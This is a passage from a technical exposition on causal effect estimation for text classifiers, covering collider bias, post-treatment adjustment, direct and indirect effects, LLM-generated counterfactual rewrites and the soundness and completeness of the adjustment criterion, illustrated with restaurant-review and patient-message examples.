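Bias can also arise when selection depends only partly on the rating. Suppose a website features 80% of its high-rated reviews and 20% of its low-rated ones, and a researcher collects only featured reviews. Being featured is a descendant of the rating, so the collection is still biased, though less so. Of the featured reviews that praise the service, 60% praise the food, compared with 66% of those that criticise it, a difference of −0.06. A course handout from UC Davis gives a similar example about newborns, where the collider is whether the baby survived. If grieving parents decline to take part, the study has conditioned on participation, which is an effect of the baby's survival.

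Selection can also push the estimate upwards. A researcher might drop three-star reviews because they are hard to classify as favourable or unfavourable. Suppose that half the reviews that praise only the food or only the service have three stars, and no other reviews do. Dropping them leaves 250 reviews that praise both, 250 that praise neither, and 125 of each mixed type. Of the remaining reviews, 67% of those that praise the service also praise the food, compared with 33% of those that don't praise the service. A model that responds only to food would therefore appear to respond to service, with an effect of +0.33.

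If food has a label, the researcher can again remove these biases by holding food fixed. The result applies to the mix of food opinions in the selected collection, which matters if the effect of service depends on the food. For an unlabelled cause such as tone, weighting can sometimes help. In the collection of featured reviews, the researcher could restore the original proportions by weighting each high-rated review by 1/0.8 and each low-rated review by 1/0.2. This requires knowing the ratings and the selection probabilities, and it can't work if the website publishes no low-rated reviews. Breen and Ermisch, in *Using inverse probability weighting to address post-outcome collider bias*, show for linear models that weighting removes the bias in some situations and only reduces it in others.

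Coppock (2019) discusses a case in which the treatment affected which texts researchers could study. White and colleagues (2015) sent election officials emails asking how to vote, signed with either a Latino or a non-Latino white name. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were, which left out officials who didn't reply. If the officials who ignored emails with Latino names would have written the curtest replies, the replies to Latino names would look friendlier on average than if those officials had answered too.

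Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that selection can substantially distort associations between variables in large health studies, whose participants are often unrepresentative. Some researchers had assumed that selection distorts averages but has little effect on associations. Epidemiologists used to consider collider bias fairly weak, according to a reading list from the Society for Epidemiologic Research (2017). They took it more seriously after a paper proposed that it explained an association with the wrong sign that had puzzled birth researchers for decades.

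### Evidence from experiments

Researchers can measure this bias in experiments, because random assignment gives them an unbiased estimate for comparison. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 articles that reported experiments and appeared in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 (46.7%), the researchers conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected. Sixteen controlled for such a variable, 11 dropped cases based on one, and eight did both. In nine of the 75 articles, the researchers' own analysis showed that the treatment had affected the variable.

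Montgomery and colleagues then ran an experiment to show how large the bias can be. They recruited 1,234 people online and showed them a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. For a random group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. Afterwards, they placed her on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. They had placed themselves on the same scale before reading the biography.

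The endorsement lowered support for Eid by 0.214 points. To imitate a common practice, Montgomery and colleagues then conditioned on the ideological distance between each participant and Eid. That distance depends on where the participant placed her ideologically after the treatment.

| Analysis | Estimated effect of the endorsement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | −0.214 | −0.301 to −0.127 |
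| Controlling for distance | −0.057 | −0.138 to 0.024 |
| Only participants within one point of Eid | +0.257 | 0.132 to 0.382 |
| Only participants further away | −0.460 | −0.567 to −0.353 |

Ideological distance plays the same role here as the star rating does for reviews. The endorsement made Eid seem more conservative, raising her average placement from 3.8 to 4.8. Participants who felt close to her after reading about Trump were therefore more conservative than those who felt close to her without that information (4.6 against 3.7 for their own ideology). Selecting participants by distance undid the balance that random assignment had created between the two groups.

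Collider bias may not explain the whole drop from −0.214 to −0.057. If the endorsement reduced support for Eid partly by making her seem more conservative, controlling for distance would also remove some of that effect. We can't separate the two with these data. The difference in the participants' own ideology is clearer evidence of collider bias, because they reported their ideology before the treatment.

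The bias can also affect whether a result is statistically significant. Montgomery and colleagues reanalysed a laboratory game by Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015), in which an authority could punish citizens who didn't contribute to a common pot. In one comparison, all authorities earned a fixed salary, but some citizens received less information about what the authority and other players had done. With all the data and no post-treatment controls, the estimated effect of limited information was −0.575 and not significant. It became −0.719, significant at the 5% level, when the analysis controlled for behaviour in earlier rounds and excluded groups in which the authority had targeted a contributor.

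Researchers sometimes try to justify controlling for a post-treatment variable by testing whether its average differs between the treated and untreated groups. Montgomery and colleagues reject this test because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the treatment has no effect on the variable, and because the average effect can be zero when positive effects on some people cancel negative effects on others. An analyst therefore can't justify holding the star rating fixed by showing that reviews describing good service and those describing bad service have similar average ratings.

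Montgomery and colleagues recommend measuring control variables before the treatment. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, point out that asking about these variables first may change how people respond to the treatment. This isn't a concern for reviews that people have already written. The analyst could replace a review's own rating with the restaurant's average rating from earlier reviews by other people, which the service in the present review can't have affected. But that average is a cruder measure of the visit, and the analyst still has to check which paths adjusting for it blocks or opens.

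### The rating as a substitute for a missing label

The analyst's original argument for adjusting for the rating has some merit when an important confounder is unmeasured. Rosenbaum wrote in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* (1984) that an estimate from an observational study can be biased whether or not it adjusts for post-treatment variables, though for different reasons. He thought adjustment might be advisable when a post-treatment variable is a plausible substitute for a missing pre-treatment one. In a study of high schools, for example, second-year test scores could stand in for scores from before high school.

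In the earlier collection where food and service go together, the true effect of service is 0.20 and the raw difference is 0.50. Suppose the food labels are missing and ratings arise with the same probabilities as before (0.9, 0.5 and 0.1). Adjusting for the rating then gives 0.36, which is still wrong but closer to the true effect, because the rating carries some information about the food. In the collection where food and service are independent, the same adjustment changes a correct estimate of 0 to −0.19. Whether adjustment helps depends on how strongly food and service are related, which an analyst can't measure without food labels.

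Rosenbaum wrote that adjustment may also be advisable when treated and untreated groups differ a lot on a post-treatment variable that researchers didn't expect the treatment to affect much, such as hormone use. The difference then probably existed before the treatment. In both cases, he thought researchers needed to test how their conclusions change under different assumptions about the treatment's effect on the variable. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) takes the more sceptical view that treating a post-treatment variable as if it were a pre-treatment one helps in few realistic applications.

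Star ratings don't fit Rosenbaum's second case, since anyone would expect service to affect them. They could fit the first only if a confounding concept had no label. In CEBaB, food, ambiance and noise all have labels, so the analyst can hold those concepts fixed and doesn't need the rating as a substitute.

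## A patient's message: when the concept changes another concept

In the restaurant graph, no concept affects another, so the analyst can hold every concept fixed except the treatment concept. This approach fails when the treatment concept changes one of the others. Gat and colleagues give a medical example. A patient describes some symptoms in a message to an online health service. A classifier then estimates from the message how likely various diseases are. The doctor wants to know how much each symptom affects the estimate, to decide which symptoms to ask about.

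The graph for this example has two diseases and three symptoms. One disease causes a cough and a loss of taste, and the other causes a sore throat. A bad cough can also cause a sore throat. All three symptoms affect the message, and the message alone determines the prediction. Each symptom also has its own background causes, so any combination of diseases and symptoms can occur.

### The paths from cough to the prediction

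If cough is the treatment concept, three paths lead from it to the prediction:

cough → message → prediction

cough → sore throat → message → prediction

cough ← first disease → loss of taste → message → prediction

A cough changes what the patient writes about coughing. It can also cause a sore throat, which changes what the patient writes about the throat. Both paths are causal, and the *total effect* of cough is its combined effect through them. The path through the first disease is a back-door path, which is open because patients who cough are more likely to have that disease and therefore to report a loss of taste.

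Loss of taste satisfies the back-door criterion on its own, because holding it fixed blocks the back-door path and it is not a descendant of cough. Sore throat is a descendant of cough and a mediator, so holding it fixed would block one of the two causal paths and remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

The first disease would also work as an adjustment set if later tests had established who had it. This disease is the true label for the classifier's prediction, and the analyst may hold it fixed because it affects the cough rather than being affected by it. The star rating of a restaurant review may not be held fixed, because service affects the rating.

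### A worked example

Take 1,000 invented messages that all report a loss of taste, so that this concept is already fixed. Half the patients have a cough. The probability of a sore throat is 0.75 for patients with a cough and 0.25 for the others. The classifier's prediction is the probability of some disease, and it averages

0.3 × cough + 0.4 × sore throat

where each symptom is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise.

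| | Cough | No cough | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat | 0.7 (375 messages) | 0.4 (125 messages) | 0.3 |
| No sore throat | 0.3 (125 messages) | 0.0 (375 messages) | 0.3 |

The average prediction is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6 with a cough and 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.1 without one. The total effect is therefore 0.5. Of this, 0.3 is the classifier's response to the cough itself. The other 0.2 arises because a cough raises the probability of a sore throat by 0.5, and a sore throat raises the prediction by 0.4.

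An analyst who applied the restaurant rule would compare messages within each row and get 0.3. Cinelli and colleagues call this error overcontrol bias. A weaker form can occur when the analyst adjusts for something the mediator affects. Suppose the health service sells throat lozenges, and 80% of patients with a sore throat have ordered some, compared with 20% of the others. Although the orders aren't part of the classifier's input, adjusting for them gives an effect of 0.44 instead of 0.5, because it partly holds the sore throat fixed.

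### Two kinds of direct effect

The estimate of 0.3 is correct for the *direct effect* of cough, which is the effect that remains when the sore throat stays the same. It is wrong for the total effect. An effect is direct only relative to the chosen mediators, in this case the sore throat. The direct effect of cough still passes through the message, as any effect on the prediction must.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes two versions. The *controlled direct effect* sets the mediator to the same value s for everyone:

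E[f(X) | do(cough = 1, sore throat = s)] − E[f(X) | do(cough = 0, sore throat = s)]

The *natural direct effect* measures how the prediction changes when only the cough changes and each patient's throat stays as it would have been without the cough. In the worked example, both direct effects are 0.3 because the contributions of the two symptoms are added together.

The controlled and natural direct effects of a cough differ if the classifier responds to the combination of a cough and a sore throat. Let the average prediction be 0 for neither symptom, 0.1 for a cough alone, 0.2 for a sore throat alone and 0.7 for both. The total effect is still 0.5. The controlled direct effect is 0.1 if nobody has a sore throat and 0.5 if everybody has one. Without a cough, a quarter of the patients would have a sore throat, so the natural direct effect is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the analyst puts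 sore throat in the adjustment set, the adjustment formula gives 0.3 instead, because it weights the two controlled effects by the share of sore throats in the whole collection, which is one half. An analyst who reports a direct effect therefore has to state which version it is.

Pearl also defines a *natural indirect effect*. Here it is the change in the average prediction if the patients had no cough but got the sore throats that a cough would have given them, which is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The direct effect of 0.2 and the indirect effect of 0.1 add up to 0.3, but the total effect is 0.5. The remaining 0.2 arises only when a cough and the sore throat it causes occur together, so neither effect includes it.

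### When the direct effect is the right question

The doctor can use the total effect to see how much a cough changes the prediction, including through anything else the cough causes. A developer who suspects that the classifier overreacts to any mention of coughing needs the direct effect, because the total effect also includes the effect of any resulting change in the throat.

Fairness audits often ask about direct effects too. Pearl quotes a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or age "and everything else had been the same". An applicant's gender may affect their work experience, but the court asks what would happen if only the gender were different and the experience stayed the same.

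In the CVs that Toker and colleagues generated, gender affects a candidate's quality label only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. A model that judged these CVs only on the direct causes of the label would show a total effect of gender but no direct effect. An auditor who wants to know whether a model penalises signs of gender should therefore measure the direct effect. But a direct effect of zero doesn't show that men and women have the same chances, because the indirect effect would remain even if an employer removed every sign of gender from the applications.

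Direct effects can also carry over better from one population to another. Pearl discusses a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which can lead to thrombosis, so its total effect, unlike its direct effect, depends on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant. Similarly, suppose that in summer a cough raises the probability of a sore throat by only 0.2. The total effect of cough on the prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.38, while the direct effect remains 0.3.

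### Fatigue and the extra assumption

The analyst can estimate the total effect without knowing what else causes sore throats. Estimating the direct effect requires the extra assumption that the adjustment set also removes any confounding between the sore throat and the prediction. Even an experiment that assigned coughs at random wouldn't guarantee this, because it wouldn't assign sore throats at random.

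*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four conditions that Pearl uses for the natural direct effect. Three concern confounding between treatment and outcome, treatment and mediator, and mediator and outcome. The fourth, cross-world independence, requires that among patients with the same measured background, the prediction a patient would get with a cough and a given state of the throat is independent of the state the throat would have been in without the cough. Nobody can check this directly, because no patient can be observed both with and without the cough. Pearl shows that it always holds if the graph has no unmeasured common causes. The controlled direct effect doesn't require cross-world independence.

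In the graph that Gat and colleagues use, the second disease affects the message only through the sore throat, so it causes no trouble. Now suppose that the disease also makes patients tired and that they mention their fatigue. This adds another path:

cough → sore throat ← second disease → fatigue → message → prediction

Sore throat is a collider on this path, so holding it fixed creates the same kind of bias as holding the star rating fixed.

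Suppose half the patients with a cough and half of those without have the second disease, and that patients report fatigue exactly when they have this disease. The probability of a sore throat is 0.9 with both the cough and the disease, 0.6 with the cough alone, 0.4 with the disease alone and 0.1 with neither. These figures average to 0.75 with a cough and 0.25 without, as before. The classifier now adds 0.3 to its prediction if the message mentions fatigue.

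| | Cough | No cough | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat | 0.88 (60% report fatigue) | 0.64 (80% report fatigue) | 0.24 |
| No sore throat | 0.36 (20% report fatigue) | 0.12 (40% report fatigue) | 0.24 |

Fatigue is equally common among patients with and without a cough, so the total effect is still 0.5, and the analyst estimates it correctly by adjusting for neither sore throat nor fatigue. Holding sore throat fixed gives 0.24, which is neither the total effect nor the direct effect of 0.3. In each row, the share of patients who report fatigue is 0.2 lower among those with a cough, which changes the estimate by 0.3 × −0.2 = −0.06.

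This could mislead an auditor. If the classifier did not use coughs at all, the estimated direct effect would be −0.06 instead of zero. If fatigue lowered the prediction by 0.3 instead of raising it, the bias would be +0.06. *Not always towards the null* points out that an analyst who wants the total effect and adjusts for such a mediator introduces two biases, one from the blocked causal path and one from the opened path. The resulting estimate can be off in either direction.

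Holding both fatigue and sore throat fixed blocks the new path and gives the direct effect of 0.3. The analyst can hold fatigue fixed because patients mention it, so someone can label it. If the disease instead showed in a listless tone that nobody had labelled, the analyst couldn't get the direct effect by adjustment but could still get the total effect.

### Asking GPT-4 to rewrite the message

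An analyst can also try to estimate either effect by having a language model rewrite the message. Gat and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-4 in 2023. The original message describes a severe and persistent cough, a sore throat that makes swallowing a bit painful, and food that tastes muted or slightly off.

For the direct effect, they asked GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep the loss of taste and the sore throat fixed. For the total effect, they asked it to weaken the cough, keep only the loss of taste fixed, and take into account that a cough could affect the sore throat. They printed two rewritten messages for each prompt.

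In both messages written with the direct-effect prompt, GPT-4 changed only the description of the cough, leaving the sentences about the throat and the sense of taste as they were. In one of the two messages written with the total-effect prompt, the patient has a sore throat "despite the mildness of the cough", and swallowing is still a bit painful, "though not severely so". In the other, the throat is only slightly sore and swallowing doesn't hurt much. Gat and colleagues think GPT-4 ignored the possible change in the throat in the first of these, although it did soften the symptom a little.

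The demonstration shows that GPT-4 could follow both kinds of instruction. But it consists of four rewrites of a single message, and Gat and colleagues didn't run a classifier on them or compare the results with a known effect. Rewriting for the total effect is much harder than for the direct effect, because the rewriter has to change the sore throat in the right proportion of cases instead of just leaving the other symptoms unchanged.

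In the worked example, if a cough never prevents a sore throat, then a third (0.25 / 0.75) of the patients with both symptoms would have had the sore throat even without the cough. A rewriter that removes the cough should therefore keep the sore throat in a third of these patients' messages and remove it in the rest, which gives an average effect of 0.57 for this group. Always keeping the sore throat would give 0.3, and always removing it would give 0.7.

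Gat and colleagues acknowledge that language models may not reproduce P(sore throat | cough) accurately. One reason is that this probability depends on which patients use the service and which diseases are circulating, and a single message contains almost no information about either. Toker and colleagues argue that language models' edits reflect heuristic assumptions rather than the mechanism that produced the texts. A stronger model than GPT-4 may know more medicine, but it would still have to guess how common sore throats are among these patients unless someone gave it the figures.

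Language models can describe a probability distribution correctly and still produce heavily biased results when asked to flip a coin or roll a die, according to *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025). *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports similar difficulties with the simple task of answering "1" with a requested probability. A rewriter with this weakness might choose the more likely outcome for the throat nearly every time.

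Gat and colleagues recommend generating several rewrites of each message and averaging the predictions. Averaging reduces random error, but the result will still be wrong if the rewriter keeps the sore throat too often. They also suggest reweighting the rewrites by the probability of a sore throat, which would correct the proportions if the analyst knew that probability. Nothing confounds cough with sore throat in their graph, so the analyst can estimate the probability from how often sore throats appear in collected messages with a cough and in those without.

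The analyst could also use a random number generator to choose, with the estimated probability, whether the patient has a sore throat, and then specify every symptom in the prompt. This would leave the language model with the easier task, which GPT-4 handled well in the demonstration. Toker and colleagues later tested several prompts on generated CVs. There too, the prompt that fixed all other concepts came slightly closer to the total effects than the one that let the language model decide how the mediators changed.

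## A drug and a later exposure: when an effect of the treatment may be adjusted for

Pearl's back-door criterion rules out adjusting for any descendant of the treatment. This is right for the star rating and the sore throat, but adjusting for some descendants does no harm. Shpitser and colleagues give a medical example. Researchers want to know how a drug affects an outcome. They know from records which patients have a chronic exposure, such as long-term alcohol abuse, but not whether it began before or after the patient took the drug.

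If the drinking came first, it is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and the researchers have to adjust for it. If it came later, it didn't affect the outcome, because the researchers measured the outcome before alcohol had time to damage the liver. The graph is then drinking ← drug → outcome. The back-door criterion rules out adjusting for the drinking, since it is an effect of the drug.

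Adjusting for the later drinking would still give the right answer. Suppose 500 patients took the drug and 500 comparable patients did not, and 70% of the first group and 50% of the second recovered. Later, 60% of those who took the drug drink heavily, compared with 20% of the others. The later drinking does not affect recovery, and the drug is their only common cause, so the recovery rates are 70% with the drug and 50% without it among both heavy drinkers and everyone else. The difference is 20 points in each stratum, so the weighted average is also 20 points, whatever the weights.

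Researchers who can't establish whether the drinking came before or after the drug can adjust for it, because doing so is valid under both graphs. Leaving it out is valid only if the drinking came later. In that case, drinking should be unrelated to recovery among patients who took the drug, but a small study may not have the power to test this. Researchers who relied on the back-door criterion alone would find no adjustment set that satisfies it under both graphs.

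### The adjustment criterion

Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins replaced the ban on all descendants with a narrower one. Their definition covers interventions on several variables at once, so it refers to *proper* causal paths. A causal path from a set of treatments to the outcome is proper if its starting point is the only treatment on it. With a single treatment, every causal path is proper.

A set Z satisfies the *adjustment criterion* if it meets two conditions:

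- Z contains no variable that lies on a proper causal path from T to the prediction, apart from T itself, and no descendant of such a variable;
- Z blocks every non-causal path from T to the prediction.

The variables that the first condition rules out are called the *forbidden set*. Strictly, Shpitser and colleagues count descendants after deleting the arrows into T. *When Listwise Deletion Works* (2026), a paper on regression with missing data, points out that this deletion makes no difference when there is only one treatment. The graph has no loops, so a variable that T affects can't also affect T, and none of the relevant arrows are deleted.

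The forbidden set includes mediators and everything that mediators affect. The lozenge orders in the medical example belong to it because a sore throat leads patients to buy lozenges. Perković, Textor and colleagues (2016), in *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes*, explain the ban on such variables with walks, which can visit the same variable twice:

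cough → sore throat → lozenges ← sore throat → message → prediction

Lozenges are a collider on this walk, so holding them fixed opens a non-causal connection between cough and prediction.

The prediction lies at the end of every causal path, so its descendants are forbidden too. If a website puts reviews with high predicted ratings on its front page, an analyst may not adjust for whether a review appeared there.

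The adjustment criterion's blocking condition is broader than Pearl's because it also covers non-causal paths that begin with an arrow out of T, such as service → rating ← food → text → prediction. Pearl doesn't need to mention these paths, since each has a collider that T affects, and a set without descendants of T leaves the path blocked there. Every set that satisfies the back-door criterion therefore also satisfies the adjustment criterion. The adjustment criterion allows some descendants of T, so an analyst who uses them has to check these paths.

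The set {food, rating} gave the right answer for the model that ignored the service. It satisfies the adjustment criterion because the rating in that case neither affected the text nor depended on it. In the full restaurant graph, an arrow joins the rating and the text, so the rating is either a mediator or an effect of the text. Adjusting for it violates the criterion in both cases.

### Soundness

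A criterion is *sound* if adjusting for any set that passes it gives the right answer. Shpitser and colleagues prove that their criterion is sound by showing that it implies ignorability, which means that f(X_t), the prediction a review would receive if its service had the value t, is independent of T given Z.

The proof uses a *twin network*, which is the causal graph drawn twice. One copy represents the actual world, in which people wrote their reviews, and the other represents an altered one, in which someone has set the service to t. The copies share all background factors. Variables that service doesn't affect, such as the food, are the same in both worlds, so they appear only once. Ignorability holds if Z d-separates the actual service from the prediction in the altered world.

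Suppose it does not, so that some open path joins the two. The analyst has measured Z in the actual world, and so holds none of the effects of service fixed in the altered world. A path that enters the altered copy can't pass through a collider there, so it has to follow the arrows forward to the prediction. Merging each variable in the altered copy with its counterpart in the actual one turns the path into a route through the original graph, and cutting out any loops leaves an ordinary open path from service to the prediction.

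If that path is non-causal, Z fails the blocking condition. If it is causal, the original route must leave the actual service along an outgoing arrow. It can then reach the altered world only through a collider, which is open only if Z contains the collider or one of its descendants. The next variable after service would then lie on a causal path and be an ancestor of something in Z, which the criterion forbids. In both cases, Z does not satisfy the criterion.

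The adjustment formula follows from ignorability in three steps:

E[f(X) | do(T = t)] = Σ_z E[f(X_t) | Z = z] P(Z = z)

= Σ_z E[f(X_t) | T = t, Z = z] P(Z = z)

= Σ_z E[f(X) | T = t, Z = z] P(Z = z)

The first line averages over the strata. The second uses ignorability, which makes the reviews with T = t representative of their stratum. The third holds because setting T to t doesn't change the text or the prediction of a review that already has T = t.

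Some statisticians object to proofs of this kind because nobody can observe f(X_t) for a review whose value of T isn't t. Shpitser and colleagues therefore give a second proof that refers only to interventions and observed data.

### Completeness

A criterion is *complete* if it accepts every set that the graph guarantees to be valid. Shpitser and colleagues prove that the adjustment criterion is complete. If a set fails it, the adjustment formula gives the wrong answer for some data-generating process with the same graph. The back-door criterion is sound but not complete, because it rejects a valid set that includes the later drinking.

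To prove completeness, we have to construct such a process for each way of failing the criterion. The effect an arrow represents may be zero, so we can set every effect to zero except those of the arrows that cause the failure.

Suppose first that Z contains a mediator. Keep only the causal path through it. The treatment then has an effect, but once the mediator is fixed nothing of the effect remains, so adjustment returns zero. If Z contains a descendant of the mediator instead, keep the causal path and the arrows leading to that descendant. Perković and colleagues calculate the error for linear effects and normally distributed variables, each with a variance of 1. Let a be the effect of cough on sore throat, b the effect of sore throat on the prediction, and c the effect of sore throat on lozenge orders. The true effect of cough is ab, and adjustment for the orders gives

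ab × (1 − c²) / (1 − a²c²)

If the effects a, b and c are all 0.5, the true effect is 0.25 and the adjusted estimate is 0.20. The estimate is smaller than the true effect whenever a, b and c are between 0 and 1.

The other way to fail is to leave a non-causal path open. If we keep only that path and the arrows from its colliders to the variables in Z that open them, the treatment has no effect on the prediction but is associated with it at fixed values of Z. We can choose the strengths of the arrows so that the association remains after averaging over Z. Adjusting for the star rating produced such an association for the model that ignored the service.

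Although the criterion is complete, a set that fails it can still give a correct or nearly correct estimate. The arrow responsible for the failure may be so weak that the error is negligible, or two errors may cancel. But to rely on this, an analyst would need to know the strengths of the effects, which the causal graph doesn't contain.

Soundness and completeness together imply that the adjustment formula holds in every process a graph allows if and only if ignorability holds in all of them. Shpitser and colleagues therefore call ignorability the logically minimal assumption for adjustment. An analyst who wants to adjust for some set but doesn't trust any particular graph can't rely on a weaker assumption.

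### Tips and restaurant reviews

In restaurant reviews, a tip can play the same role as the later drinking. Suppose the analyst can link each review to a payment record that shows whether the customer left a generous tip. Good service leads to better tips, but customers don't mention the tip in the review, and it doesn't affect what they write. The tip is a descendant of service, so the back-door criterion excludes it. But it is not in the forbidden set, because it is neither on a causal path from service to the prediction nor an effect of any later variable on such a path.

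If only service affects the tip, the set {food, ambiance, noise, tip} satisfies the adjustment criterion. No path between service and the prediction runs through the tip, and the other three concepts block the back-door paths. The set {tip} fails because it leaves open back-door paths such as service ← U → food → text → prediction.

Now let good food lead to better tips as well. This adds a path on which the tip is a collider:

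service → tip ← food → text → prediction

Holding the tip fixed opens this path, but holding food fixed blocks it again, so the larger set remains valid. The set {tip} already failed because it leaves the back-door paths open, and now it also fails because it opens this path.

The earlier example with food and service shows how large the errors can be. The model's average prediction is 0.1 + 0.2 × service + 0.5 × food, so the true effect of service is 0.20. When the tip depends only on service, we assume that 80% of customers who praise the service tip generously, compared with 20% of the others. When it depends on both concepts, we assume that the probability of a generous tip is 0.9 if the review praises both, 0.5 if it praises one, and 0.1 if it praises neither. The table gives the estimated effect of service for each adjustment set.

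| Food and service in the collection | What affects the tip | No adjustment | {tip} | {food} | {food, tip} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go together | service | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Go together | service and food | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Independent | service | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Independent | service and food | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When only service affects the tip, adjusting for the tip alone doesn't change the estimate, whether or not the estimate was correct, because the tip carries no information about the food beyond what service already gives. When food affects the tip too, the adjustment does change the estimate, which happens to move closer to the true value in the second row and further from it in the fourth.

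Adjusting for the tip is harmless only if certain arrows are missing from the graph. Suppose some customers write about their generosity, so a generous tip raises the prediction by 0.1. Service changes the probability of a generous tip by 0.6, so the total effect of service rises from 0.20 to 0.26. The tip is now a mediator, and adjusting for {food, tip} still gives 0.20 because it leaves out the effect that passes through the tip.

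Another problem is that warm-hearted customers may both tip well and write in a warmer tone. Suppose half the customers are warm-hearted, regardless of the food and service, and their tone raises the prediction by 0.2. If the tip depends on service and warmth with the same probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, adjusting for {food, tip} gives 0.16. Adjusting for the tip opens the path service → tip ← warmth → text → prediction, and we can't block it by adjusting for tone because nobody has labelled the tone. Adjusting for food alone still gives 0.20.

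Listing paths by hand is practical for graphs this small, but a graph with ten variables besides the treatment and the outcome has almost ten million paths between those two if every pair of variables is joined by an arrow. *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (van der Zander, Liśkiewicz and Textor, 2018) gives an equivalent test that doesn't list them. Z passes if it avoids the forbidden set and d-separates the treatment from the outcome after the first arrow of every proper causal path is deleted. For service, this means deleting the arrow to the text but keeping the arrow to the tip, so the test still detects any path that holding the tip fixed would open. The running time grows in proportion to the number of variables and arrows, and the free program dagitty can run the test.

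### Why one treated concept never needs its descendants

In every row of the table, {food} does as well as {food, tip}. This is an example of a general result. By Theorem 5 of Shpitser and colleagues, removing the descendants of the treatment from any valid adjustment set leaves a set that satisfies the back-door criterion.

The proof for a single treatment begins by supposing that removing the descendants of service from a valid set opens a back-door path. Removing a variable can open a path only if the variable was blocking it, so some removed variable D must be a non-collider on the path. At least one of the path's arrows at D therefore points away from D. Following the arrows in that direction can't lead to a collider, because the collider would be a descendant of service. The remaining set contains no such descendants, so the collider would block the path.

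The arrows therefore lead all the way to one end of the path. That end can't be service, because service affects D and the graph has no loops. So it must be the prediction, which puts D on a causal path from service to the prediction. D is then in the forbidden set and can't be part of a valid adjustment set.

An analyst who studies one concept can therefore use Pearl's back-door criterion to find out whether adjustment is possible. If no set of measured variables satisfies the criterion, then no set of measured variables is valid for adjustment. Van der Zander and colleagues add that, for a single treatment, any valid set from which nothing can be removed without making it invalid also satisfies the back-door criterion.

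*An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) treats the incompleteness of the back-door criterion as an advantage, because analysts who follow it avoid variables that are valid controls but don't help to identify the effect. Adjusting for such variables also divides a finite collection into smaller cells. The worked example has only 100 reviews that praise the service and criticise the food, and splitting them by tip leaves 80 in one cell and 20 in the other.

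The theorem applies to a known graph, so it doesn't justify dropping drinking from the adjustment set while the drug researchers are unsure where drinking belongs in the graph.

*Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) proves that, when variables are ordered so that every cause comes before its effects, a valid adjustment set stays valid if the analyst drops any variable placed after the outcome. The tip affects nothing else in the graph, so the analyst can place it last and drop it by this rule too.

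### Changing two concepts at once

An analyst may also want the effect of a joint change, such as how much the prediction rises if both the food and the service go from criticised to praised. In the worked example, this is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, the difference between two cells of the table.

Adding the separate effects gives the same figure there, 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, but only because the contributions are additive. In the collection where service matters only if the food is good, the joint effect is also 0.7, and the effect of service is 0.2. The effect of food is 0.7 in reviews that praise the service, which make up 70% of the collection, and 0.3 in the rest, so it averages 0.58. The separate effects add up to 0.78, which overstates the joint effect.

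In the full restaurant graph, the right adjustment set for a joint change in service and food is {ambiance, noise}. The analyst compares reviews that praise both treated concepts with reviews that criticise both, within strata that agree on the other two. But consider this path:

service ← U → food → text → prediction

This path is non-causal, and neither ambiance nor noise blocks it. Pearl's criterion for several treatments must hold for each treatment separately, so {ambiance, noise} fails. The analyst can't add food, which is a treatment, or U, which nobody has measured. The set also fails the 2010 version of the adjustment criterion by Shpitser and colleagues, which requires Z to block every non-causal path.

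The path does not bias the estimate, because the analyst is already comparing reviews by their value of food. Shpitser revised the criterion in an unpublished addendum in 2012, and later papers require Z to block only the *proper* non-causal paths. Van der Zander and colleagues state the criterion in this form. The path above is not proper, since it passes through a second treatment. Perković and colleagues proved the revised criterion sound and complete, because nobody had published proofs for it. With one treatment, the original and revised versions are equivalent.

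The same revision matters when one treated concept affects another. The controlled direct effect of a cough compares two joint interventions that set the sore throat to the same value. For the joint treatment {cough, sore throat}, the path sore throat ← cough → message → prediction starts with an arrow into a treatment, and no permitted variable can block it, so no set satisfies the back-door criterion. The revised criterion does not require blocking this path, because it passes through cough, the other treatment, and {loss of taste} satisfies it. If the second disease also causes fatigue that patients mention, the set must include fatigue.

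Joint treatments also limit Theorem 5. Shpitser and colleagues state it for any number of treatments, but Perković and colleagues give graphs with two treatments in which every valid set contains descendants of one of them. Their graphs are abstract, but a patient's message can have the same structure. Suppose an analyst wants the joint effect of a cough and a headache. A cough makes patients sleep badly, bad sleep makes them drink more coffee, and too much coffee gives them a headache. Stress also makes people drink more coffee, and it gives their messages an anxious tone that nobody has labelled. A questionnaire records sleep and coffee, but patients don't mention either in the message. Two paths matter:

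headache ← coffee ← stress → message → prediction

cough → poor sleep → coffee ← stress → message → prediction

Holding coffee fixed blocks the open path from headache. But coffee is a collider on the path from cough, so holding it fixed opens that path, and the analyst must also hold sleep fixed to block it again. The set {poor sleep, coffee} is valid, although both variables are descendants of cough. Neither is in the forbidden set, because they affect the message only through the headache, which is itself a treatment. Removing both from the adjustment set would leave the path from headache open.

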